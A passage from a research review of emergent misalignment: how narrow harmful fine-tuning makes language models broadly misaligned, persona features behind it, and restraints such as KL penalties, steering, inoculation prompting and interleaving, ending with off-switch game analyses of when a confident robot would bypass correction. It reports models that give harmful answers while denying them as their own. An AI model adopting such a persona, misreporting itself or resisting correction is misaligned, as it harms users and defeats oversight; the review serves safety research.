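The prior matters more under square-root growth. Starting odds of 1 to 100 cut the number of examples needed from 177 to 45, and odds of 1 to 100 million raise it to 707. Square-root growth also makes weak evidence much weaker. If the first example multiplies the odds by only 1.1, the reversal takes over 9,000 examples instead of 97.

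In the right-hand column, 100 examples move the log odds three quarters of the way to the crossover, but the model would still act honestly 91% of the time. Something similar happened when Puri and Prakash trained a reward model on harmful medical advice. The sound answer lost most of its lead before the model's choices changed much.

### Looking for the character inside the model

If fine-tuning brings out an existing character, the model should contain some trace of that character beforehand. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data, to look for one. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that became most active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then added each one to the original model's activations to see its effect. The feature with the strongest effect was the "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations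 from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

Several of the other strong features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice, so training doesn't seem to bring out a single villainous persona. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had more active sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

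Similar signs appeared after reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a version of o3-mini for insecure code or bad advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". They suggest that a single score for each answer can cause broad misalignment because the model already contains a representation of misaligned behavior.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Adding a single feature made one model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, while fine-tuning on bad advice never raised the rate above 35% in any of the four. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Still, only a fifth of the features that looked relevant caused misalignment, and the ones that rose most during fine-tuning were no more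 likely to cause it.

Vetter and colleagues then collected the web documents in which these features were most active, many of them stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same content did. The persona account can explain this, because a story about a villain is not evidence that the Assistant is one. Liu and colleagues saw the same contrast in prompts, where bad advice had much more effect when presented as the assistant's own earlier answers than when presented as documents. However, Vetter and colleagues can't rule out that the wording of model-written text also made a difference.

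The most direct test is Nadaf (2026), *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf ran the same responses through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as careful, so any difference in the activations came from the description. The differences for four unrelated topics lay largely in the same few directions, which together form a subspace.

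Removing that subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45% of the time. The subspace partly overlaps with the direction that *The Assistant Axis* describes, which tracks how much a model is acting as its usual Assistant. Removing only the part outside that overlap still cut misalignment to zero.

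But the model without the subspace didn't learn the bad advice in its training data either. Perhaps a model that can't represent a reckless speaker can't learn to give reckless advice on any subject. Nadaf says the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

Nadaf also compared the persona account with a simpler one, in which training on a narrow task happens to move weights that affect other behaviour. If the examples are evidence about a character, the same amount of bad data should do more harm when it covers more subjects, because the variety rules out characters who are bad at only one thing. Spreading about 230,000 tokens of bad data over four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 128 nats. An equally varied mixture of good data raised it by 115 nats, so most of the increase did not depend on the advice being bad. The 13-nat difference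 is statistically reliable, and a separate comparison with four single-subject models merged into one gave nearly the same excess.

The models' written answers are less convincing. After training on four subjects, 27% of answers were misaligned, against an average of 15% for single subjects, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance. Training on code and finance alone produced 41%. Nadaf also did not reproduce the effect of intent. Models trained on insecure code without a stated reason were misaligned 2% to 5% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8% for those trained on the same code with an educational purpose. All these results come from one model of moderate size, in which emergent misalignment is weak.

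### Distance from the training data

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* explains the spread of harm by how closely a prompt resembles the training data, rather than by a character the model adopts. The researchers measured the distance between the original model's activations on each of 822 prompts and its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

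These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the network layer that gave the best result, so distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well. For the three advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. For the insecure-code dataset, the closer prompts weren't more open-ended, but the correlation still held.

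Models fine-tuned on insecure code behave differently from models told to play an evil character, which suggests that fine-tuning does more than switch the model to such a character. In four fine-tuned models, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75. In the original models, it was −0.08 with an instruction to be evil and +0.43 with eight evil examples in the prompt.

The internal directions associated with misalignment also differ between datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%. Changing only the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

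Both accounts could be partly right. A bad medical answer might be strong evidence about how the Assistant answers medical questions and weaker evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. In Chu and Ghahramani's kernel, each judgement likewise counts most for similar items. The persona account needs a similar rule to predict how far a lesson will spread, and distance in the original model's activations is the best candidate so far.

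### Damaged or inconsistent characters

Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 people, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent, by an average of 75% across four models after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code.

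A general loss of ability doesn't seem to be the cause. Scores on a broad knowledge test didn't fall detectably, and GPT-4o followed a simple instruction in the same answer format correctly 300 times out of 300. However, much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself, since training on secure code caused most of the loss of consistency. The evidence from inside the network is weaker. In one model, the activations for different personas varied along fewer directions after harmful training. The difference from secure training averaged only half a percentage point across all layers, but reached 7 points at the final layer. Costa and Vicente say this collapse can happen alongside a change of character, and they don't present it as a replacement for that explanation.

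In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether the character is consistent. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when these three models answered 350 questions ten times each, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

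The insecure-code model also tended not to identify harmful answers as its own. When asked which of two answers it was more likely to give, it picked its own 97% of the time if that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful. A preliminary look at the activations suggests that the models represent harmful behaviour and self-assessment almost independently. The persona account could explain the 14% by assuming that a malicious character would lie about itself, but it would then fit both a model that describes itself as misaligned and one that doesn't, so it couldn't predict which to expect.

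Some evidence also suggests that emergent misalignment is more than role-playing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to play a character changed how it talked but had little effect on which claims its internal activations represented as true. Emergent misalignment changed those representations broadly, well outside the subject of the training data.

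### How strong is the prior on a character?

The accounts differ on how many examples it takes to change a model's existing behaviour. If examples are evidence about a character, the number depends on what they reveal. About 13 clear examples would overcome odds of 10,000 to 1 against the character being a villain, or 177 if evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. If the prompt makes the behaviour innocent, no number of examples would be enough. A trait that no one in the pretraining data has would probably take much longer to learn. A developer who holds this view would worry less about a dataset's size than about what kind of person would have written it.

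If the distance account is right, the strength of the prior varies from prompt to prompt. A few hundred examples might be enough for questions that resemble the training data but far too few for distant ones. Developers could measure these distances before training and test the nearest unrelated prompts first. If the main problem is damage to the model's characters, the number of examples is a poor measure of it. Harmless data also cause some of the damage, so the size of the update should matter at least as much as the content of the examples.

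KL divergence is a poor guide to a change of character, because a modest change of style in every sentence can produce more of it than replacing an honest assistant with a villain. Suppose a model's responses are a mixture of the assistant's and the villain's, and training changes only the weights in the mixture. The KL divergence between the new and old responses then can't exceed the KL divergence between the new and old weights. For a complete switch to a villain whose weight started at 1 in 10,000, that limit is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, for a whole response of any length. In some runs of Kruzhilov's experiments, models moved by at least 0.54 nats per token, or at least 54 nats over 100 tokens.

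Averaging over prompts makes the switch even harder to see. An honest assistant and a villain may give the same answer when asked for a spreadsheet formula or the capital of France. If their answers differ on only one prompt in 100, a complete switch from one to the other adds at most 0.09 nats to the average, far less than the 0.69 nats for always opening with "Certainly".

The KL coefficient doesn't offer much protection at its usual values. Suppose the reference model acts as a flatterer 1 time in 10,000, and raters in the tone case prefer the flatterer's answers to the honest doctor's 72% of the time. That preference corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.92. At β = 0.1, the lead multiplies the flatterer's odds by exp(9.2), or about 10,000, so the optimal policy acts as a flatterer half the time. At β = 1, the same lead would raise the flatterer's share to only about 1 in 4,000.

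## Which restraints keep a narrow lesson narrow

A fair test of a restraint has to measure both off-target change and how much of the intended lesson the model still learns, because a model that learns nothing shows no off-target change. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) measured both for five restraints in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. All their experiments on misalignment used supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs.

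Kaczér and colleagues trained the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples from one of four datasets, which contained either Betley's insecure code or subtly harmful advice on law, medicine or security. The intended lesson is therefore the harmful behaviour itself, which is an unusual goal but easy to score. A restraint works if the model still gives harmful answers to 30 new questions from the training field but gives none to Betley's eight broad questions, each asked in three formats.

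### Five restraints, four harmful datasets

The KL penalty adds a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = L_CE + λ × KL(θ, θ₀)

Here θ is the model in training, θ₀ is the original, and the divergence covers only the training examples. The feature-space penalty, called LDIFS, instead measures how far the model's internal activations have moved:

L = L_CE + λ × ‖x − x₀‖²

The vectors x and x₀ contain the activations of the new and original models at every fifth layer.

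Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations at one layer during training:

h̃ = h + α × e

To find the vector e, the researchers averaged the model's activations while it answered under an evil instruction and subtracted the average under a helpful one. They added e during training and removed it afterward. Because e already makes the model more evil, training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction.

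Inoculation prompting does something similar through the system prompt. The line "You are an evil, malicious assistant" is included during training and removed at test time.

The fifth restraint, interleaving, adds ordinary questions with good answers to the training data without changing the loss. Kaczér and colleagues took these from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and added 5% to each training set, or about 270 examples. They tried random examples, examples selected by a score described below, and random questions with new answers from the original model.

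The table averages their results over the four datasets. "Broad" is the percentage of harmful answers to the general questions, and "narrow" is the percentage to questions in the training field, where a high number means the model learned the lesson.

| Restraint | 7B broad | 7B narrow | 32B broad | 32B narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
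| Feature-space penalty, λ = 1 | 18.8 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Preventive steering, α = 5 | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |
| Interleaving, original model's answers | 1.9 | 36.6 | 5.1 | 42.9 |

The feature-space penalty did nothing useful. The KL penalty and steering nearly eliminated broad misalignment, but they also removed much of the lesson. Only interleaving removed most of the broad misalignment and kept nearly all of the lesson in both models.

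Small differences in the table mean little, because each result comes from a single run and the researchers chose the coefficients using the same tests. The same coefficient doesn't suit every dataset. With α = 1.5 instead of 5, steering cut broad misalignment from medical data to 1.5% and kept almost all of the lesson (49.5% harmful medical answers, against 51.7% with no restraint). That is about as good as selected interleaving on the same data, with more coherent answers. On legal data, α = 1.5 halved the lesson and still left 7% broad misalignment.

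### Why the KL penalty blocks some lessons

Kaczér and colleagues tried five strengths of the KL penalty on the 7-billion-parameter model. These are the percentages of harmful answers for two of the datasets:

| λ | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow | Legal, broad | Legal, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 25.3 | 22.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 | 23.5 | 22.1 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
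| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

Increasing the penalty reduces broad misalignment before it weakens the lesson, even though the penalty applies only to the training examples. This is likely because general questions are less like the training data, so the model has to move further before its answers to them change. For code, λ = 0.03 was close to ideal because it cut broad misalignment from 4% to 0.5% and hardly changed the share of insecure code. No setting worked nearly as well for legal advice.

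But the penalty doesn't remove the model's tendency towards broad misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little more training without the penalty brought the misalignment back. Soligo and colleagues also found that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one field only.

The penalty can also block harmless lessons. To test this, Kaczér and colleagues invented OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. When plus and times swap places, for example, 4 + 2 equals 8. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 30% to 38% on the three altered versions. With the KL penalty at λ = 0.1, it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. On the version with normal symbols, it scored 48%, the best result of any method.

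A calculation for a single token shows why unfamiliar lessons suffer most. Suppose the original model gives the new answer probability q, and training raises it to p. If the KL divergence runs from the new model to the original, the loss is lowest where

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + 1/(λp)

With λ = 0.1, an answer that started at 1 in 100 ends up at 99.6%, and one that started at 1 in a million ends up at 69%. With λ = 1, they end up at 28% and 9%. A capable model gives 6 nearly all the probability as the answer to 4 + 2, so the penalty is very large for the change that OpSwap requires.

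However, this doesn't fully explain a score of zero. Solutions contain several altered steps, but even five tokens, each with a 69% chance of being right, would all be right 16% of the time. One pass through the data may have been too short for a penalised model to learn the new rule. The formula also doesn't show whether the code averages the penalty over tokens or sums it, and summing would make the penalty far stronger.

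The KL penalty didn't prevent learning on a more realistic task, FoQA, which asks questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The answers are phrases from a passage. The original model scored 0%, ordinary fine-tuning reached 42%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 45%. Since the answers are already in the passage, the original model probably gave them a much higher probability than it gave 4 + 2 = 8. Kaczér and colleagues call it an open question how often the penalty would interfere with real tasks.

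They also ran a small reinforcement learning test, using 1,000 school mathematics problems and a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a restraint and to 88% with a KL coefficient of 0.1, but fell to 61% with a coefficient of 1. Preventive steering with α = 5 lowered it to 38%, perhaps because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own training answers while the evil vector is active. Inoculation and interleaving did not harm learning. The test measured only learning, so it doesn't show whether any of the restraints prevents misalignment in reinforcement learning.

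### What 270 ordinary examples do

Kaczér and colleagues selected the interleaved examples by comparing an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones. For each candidate answer they calculated the average loss per token under both, and scored the example by the relative gap:

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

The small constant ε keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. If an answer has a loss of 1.2 under the misaligned models and 0.8 under the aligned one, its score is about 0.5. The misaligned models were trained on the other three datasets, so the method works on harmful data that is new to them.

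The gap in loss also measures evidence. With a gap of 0.05 per token, the aligned model is exp(5), or about 150, times as likely to write a given 100-token answer. In the earlier calculation with honest and malicious characters, a good example divided the odds of malice by some factor g, and this method picks the examples with the largest g.

Refusals ranked near the top because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on them made general answers less coherent, so the final version drops any answer with a word such as "sorry" near the beginning.

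Selecting the extra examples by loss gap, rather than at random, had less effect on misalignment than on coherence. With only 1% extra data (54 examples), average broad misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model fell to 9.6% with selected examples and 10.1% with random ones. With 50% extra data, 26% of general answers were incoherent with random examples and 13% with selected ones. In the larger model, the original model's own answers did about as well as selected examples at 5%, and left only 2% of general answers incoherent, compared with 8% for selected examples. The case for selecting by loss gap is therefore strongest for the 7-billion-parameter model.

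Another advantage of using the original model's answers is that they serve as an explicit prior. The cross-entropy loss, averaged over answers drawn from the original model, equals the KL divergence from the original to the new model, plus a constant. This direction of KL acts like a Dirichlet prior, with the 270 answers as its pseudo-count. Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty resists change on the training examples, where the developer wants change, while interleaving resists it on ordinary questions. That would explain why random and selected interleaving learned OpSwap as well as unrestrained training did.

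The content of the added data matters too. In experiments by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, bad health advice caused misalignment even when 75% of the dataset was good health advice. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, adding 5% general data removed most of the misalignment. The two studies used different models, but Kaczér and colleagues also conclude that general examples work better than good examples from the same field. This may be because correct medical answers teach the model little about how to answer other questions.

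### Changing what an example implies

A KL penalty limits how far the training examples can move the model, whatever they are evidence of, while inoculation prompting changes what they are evidence of.

In the earlier calculation, malice became the more likely explanation at the 14th harmful example. If a penalty halved each example's effect on the log odds, this would happen at the 27th, but everything the developer wanted to teach would also take twice as many examples. If the training prompt asks for a villain, however, an obedient honest assistant would write the same harmful answer as a malicious one, so the answer is no longer evidence of malice. Anything the instruction doesn't explain, such as a new output format, keeps its full weight as evidence.

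Two groups proposed the method in 2025 in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction works only if its meaning fits the unwanted trait, which supports this explanation. They suggest the model may learn to show the trait only when something in the context calls for it. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back.

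*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing an instruction that, before training, makes the model show as much of the unwanted trait and as little of the wanted one as possible. The more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted trait, the less of that trait remains after training. In the tone case, an instruction to tell patients what they want to hear might reduce how much flattery the model learns. But it would probably also make the answers warmer before training, and the model would then learn less warmth.

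Many instructions fail this test. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often didn't produce the harmful behaviour they were supposed to absorb, possibly because the untrained model refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings to find a better one, which asked the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". A weak instruction could explain why inoculation removed only 39% of the average broad misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model, compared with 85% in their larger one. They don't report how strongly their prompt elicited the behaviour in either model.

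Inoculation can have side effects. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on responses that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, inoculating against Spanish also changed how well the model learned to write in capitals, and the researchers don't know why.

### Can training stop in time?

Early stopping should work if the model learns the lesson before the misalignment appears. Researchers have come to opposite conclusions about whether it does.

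Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on secure and insecure code with five random seeds, and tested it every ten steps. At first, the log-probabilities of misaligned choices changed quickly with both kinds of code. After about 40 steps, they kept rising with insecure code but levelled off or fell with secure code. The models' coding behaviour had diverged earlier, and the models kept improving at their coding task afterwards. Betley and colleagues concluded that simple measures such as early stopping wouldn't solve the problem, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. In the introduction, they describe the task and the misalignment as "closely intertwined", but in the results section they say the two are "not tightly coupled" in a way that would let early stopping work. They also didn't compare stopped models with fully trained ones. A referee complained in the journal's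 *Peer Review File* that the paper evaluated no defences at all.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each on secure and insecure code for 43 steps, usually with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three other models did with one. For those seven runs, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its secure-code control. By then the models had learned 93% of the task on average (range 75% to 100%).

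These findings conflict less than the conclusions. Betley and colleagues' 40 steps covered about 700 examples, roughly an eighth of the data. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still "safe" after eight steps of 128 examples, or 1,024 in total. In both studies, the model learned to write insecure code before it became measurably misaligned. Betley and colleagues also tracked log-probabilities, which can shift well before a model's written answers do. Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models don't include the one Betley and colleagues used, so nobody has applied both definitions to the same run.

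Schreiber and Goldstein's definition of a safe checkpoint is generous, because a difference can be real without being statistically significant. One Llama-3.1-70B run ended 0.99 points below its control on a ten-point scale and counted as aligned, with a p-value of 0.051, while a Qwen3-235B run that ended 1.02 points below counted as misaligned.

Stopping early may also hide misalignment without preventing it. When Schreiber and Goldstein told the early-stopped Qwen3-235B to be malicious, evil or insecure, it gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code control. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to its control.

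Harmful advice is a harder case than code. After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint with at least 90% of the training done; the average was 39%. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 93% for code, because Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress by training loss here and by coding skill in the code experiments. Loss of truthfulness was easier to avoid, with a safe checkpoint past 90% in four of six cases.

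*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could let a model learn a narrow lesson with less harm. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 schedules, some falling smoothly and others rising and falling repeatedly. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest alignment advantage in such a pair was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but it shrank to between 1.5 and 4 points on larger sets of 200 and 320 questions. The choice of schedule therefore didn't clearly improve the tradeoff between training loss and alignment, though the test covered only one model and one dataset.

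The result agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's medical experiments more than it conflicts with their coding ones. Financial advice, like medical advice, is much closer to general questions about harm than code is. Both kinds of data also share a format, in which people ask for advice, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that format matters by itself. Early stopping seems to help when the lesson is far from the behaviour the developer wants to protect. Warmth is very close to flattery, so the tone case probably resembles medical advice more than code.

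Waiting until the end of an epoch is probably too late. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average misalignment rate of 31.9% after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning and 33.5% after three. Betley and colleagues also found that extra epochs made little difference, as did removing weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero.

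A lower learning rate is an option when a company sells fine-tuning but doesn't release checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. This is a good result from one attempt, but the remaining gap from the secure-code model was highly significant.

### What carries over to preference pairs

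None of these experiments tests whether a restraint stops a few hundred preference pairs from causing broad change. The nearest evidence comes from *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), in which Zhao, Xiao and colleagues compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. They turned survey answers into pairs of opinions and trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to match 13 demographic groups. On questions where the groups disagreed, the original models gave the target group's most common answer 29% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 38%, and DPO raised it to 41%.

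Zhao and colleagues also measured sycophancy on prompts unrelated to the surveys. DPO moved the models less in clearly harmful directions than supervised fine-tuning did, while teaching more of the lesson. But each group had at least 13,500 pairs, and the study didn't vary the strength of the restraint.

*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) reports less favourable results for DPO. It compares how much each method strengthens a target value, such as security or stimulation, with how much it shifts other values. Supervised fine-tuning strengthened stimulation by 0.25 and DPO by 0.08, with almost identical shifts in other values. DPO strengthened power by 0.09, while supervised fine-tuning slightly weakened it. Both methods weakened security. These averages cover at most six checkpoints each, but they don't suggest that DPO keeps lessons narrow in general.

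The KL penalty carries over most directly because DPO already has one. Its known weaknesses also carry over, since it covers only the judged prompts and unanimous labels can overwhelm it.

Inoculation may not work in ordinary DPO. In supervised fine-tuning, an instruction that already produces the unwanted trait leaves little for training to add. But DPO measures log-probabilities relative to the reference model. If the reference model sees the same instruction, the log-probability gap Δ starts at zero, no matter how much the instruction makes both models flatter. The first training step is then as strong as it would have been without the instruction. The model might still learn to flatter only when told to, but the usual reason for expecting inoculation to work doesn't apply.

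A possible fix is to show the instruction to the policy but hide it from the reference. If the instruction alone widens the gap by 20 nats in favour of the flattering answer, the initial push at β = 0.1 falls from 0.05 to 0.012. Nobody seems to have tried this. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the fix, because it compares the policy's answers with each other. If the instruction makes all of them equally flattering, the reward can't favour flattery. The theory of Wichers and colleagues covers rewards and labels as well as demonstrations.

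Interleaving is the most promising restraint, because a developer can alternate preference training with ordinary examples under any loss function. Kaczér and colleagues did this in their reinforcement learning test without slowing learning. Kolář, who added DPO pairs to supervised fine-tuning, found that steering with good examples alone failed. That is hard to reconcile with Kaczér and colleagues' success using only good examples, though the two studies used different models and chose their examples differently.

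The right number of examples to add is unknown. For 500 comparisons about tone, 5% would be 25 examples, and half of the broad misalignment remained in Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model even with 54 added. If the proportion matters, 25 might be enough, because there is also less training to counteract. But if the added examples have to cover the behaviour they protect, 25 ordinary questions can't cover much of what a capable assistant does.

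## When the model and the labels disagree

Limiting an update preserves the model's existing behaviour, which makes sense only if that behaviour is better than what the labels would teach. Suppose a rater in the tone case prefers an answer that leaves out a warning about mixing two drugs. When the model judges the same pair, it ranks the answer with the warning higher. Either the rater missed something or the model's ranking overstates the danger.

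If the developer knows how reliable the model and the raters are, Bayes' rule shows which to follow. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance that the answer with the warning is better, and such estimates are right about 80% of the time, but a rater prefers the answer without it. If raters are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent of the model's, the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, which still favors the model's choice. If raters are right 90% of the time, it falls to 31%, which favors the rater's. With only one verdict, the developer can follow the more reliable side, but it is hard to know which side that is.

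### What the model knows and what it can't know

A capable model has learned from text by an enormous number of people, much of it about what they value. The tone dataset contains 500 verdicts, some of them mistaken, perhaps from ten people following one set of instructions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) turns this into a formal argument for a strong prior. A learner with few labels and many possible hypotheses will overfit unless a prior favours some hypotheses over others. The best prior is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the process that generates the data, and a pretrained model is the closest available approximation to that process. But this argument is about priors in general, and the best available prior can still be badly wrong about terminal diagnoses.

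In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used pretrained models to label comparisons without human labels, searching for a set of labels in which each label is predictable from the others and none contradict. Reward models trained on these labels agreed with the majority vote of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for reward models trained on human labels from one annotator per pair. Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model on 5,000 pairs labelled by the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet, and used it to train an assistant. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels.

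That experiment relied on the model's judgement but changed its behaviour a great deal. A KL penalty discourages changes to the model's behaviour, so evidence that models judge well isn't evidence for a high KL coefficient.

In the same study, Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than chance. Its pretraining data could not have revealed this preference, so it could only have learned it from new judgements.

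A model's mistakes also do more damage than a rater's, because a careless verdict affects only one pair out of 500, while a model's mistaken habit affects every conversation in which it comes up. People therefore need to be able to correct a model that is confident and wrong. They can't do that with 500 good labels if the model's prior is strong enough to resist 500 bad ones.

### The off-switch game

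Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine has reason to accept correction. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know for certain. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If p(U) is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

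E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 1 with 90% probability and −4 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. If the person always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.9, because they block the bad cases. If the person makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 0.77.

Now suppose the robot is 99% sure. It estimates that acting is worth 0.95 and waiting for the same fallible person is worth 0.89, so it expects to do better by bypassing the switch. This is true whenever its confidence is above about 97%. If the robot is overconfident and the true probability is still 90%, bypassing the person yields 0.27 less on average than waiting.

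When the robot's belief is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting becomes

σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope p′ measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's real value. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from the person's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the person overruled it at random. If the robot has no uncertainty, σ is zero and only the second term remains.

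Adding doubt for its own sake does harm, however. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations of the game, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. These results support an accurate prior strength over a weak one.

The agent in the game chooses whether to accept correction. In ordinary fine-tuning, the developer makes that choice for the language model by setting the KL coefficient and the number of steps. A developer who chooses settings that let the labels barely affect the model is making the same decision as the overconfident robot, which is to reject correction.

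The result also depends on the person having at least as much information as the robot. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side private information and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off. Letting the two communicate in a limited way could even make the robot defer less. Similarly, the model's drug warning may be based on an interaction that the raters have never heard of. If the model can't explain the danger to them, their verdicts are weak evidence that the warning is unnecessary.

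### When obedience beats inference

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives repeated orders from a person. In each round, the person orders one of ten actions, and the value of an action is a weighted sum of ten features. Only the person knows the weights, and the person sometimes orders the wrong action. An obedient robot follows every order, including the mistaken ones. An inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated value.

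If the robot's model of the person is right, acting on the posterior mean of the person's preferences never does worse on average than obeying every order. The person's mistakes partly cancel over many orders, so the robot learns what the person wants more accurately than any single order expresses it. Its eventual advantage over obedience is largest with the most erratic people, although it learns more slowly from them. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are right.

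A missing feature can reverse this. If the person cares about something that the robot's model leaves out, the robot treats sensible orders as mistakes and can do worse than if it had obeyed. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm, because the robot can learn to ignore them. In the tone case, a reward model that represented only warmth and length would treat a vote for the more accurate answer as noise, and adding more votes of that kind wouldn't help.

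Milli and colleagues found some advantages in using the maximum-likelihood estimate, which ignores the prior. A robot that uses it is at least as likely to obey a person's first order as any other robot that infers the person's preferences. It also acts the same way if it misjudges how error-prone the person is, whereas that mistake can lead a robot that uses the posterior mean to act wrongly.

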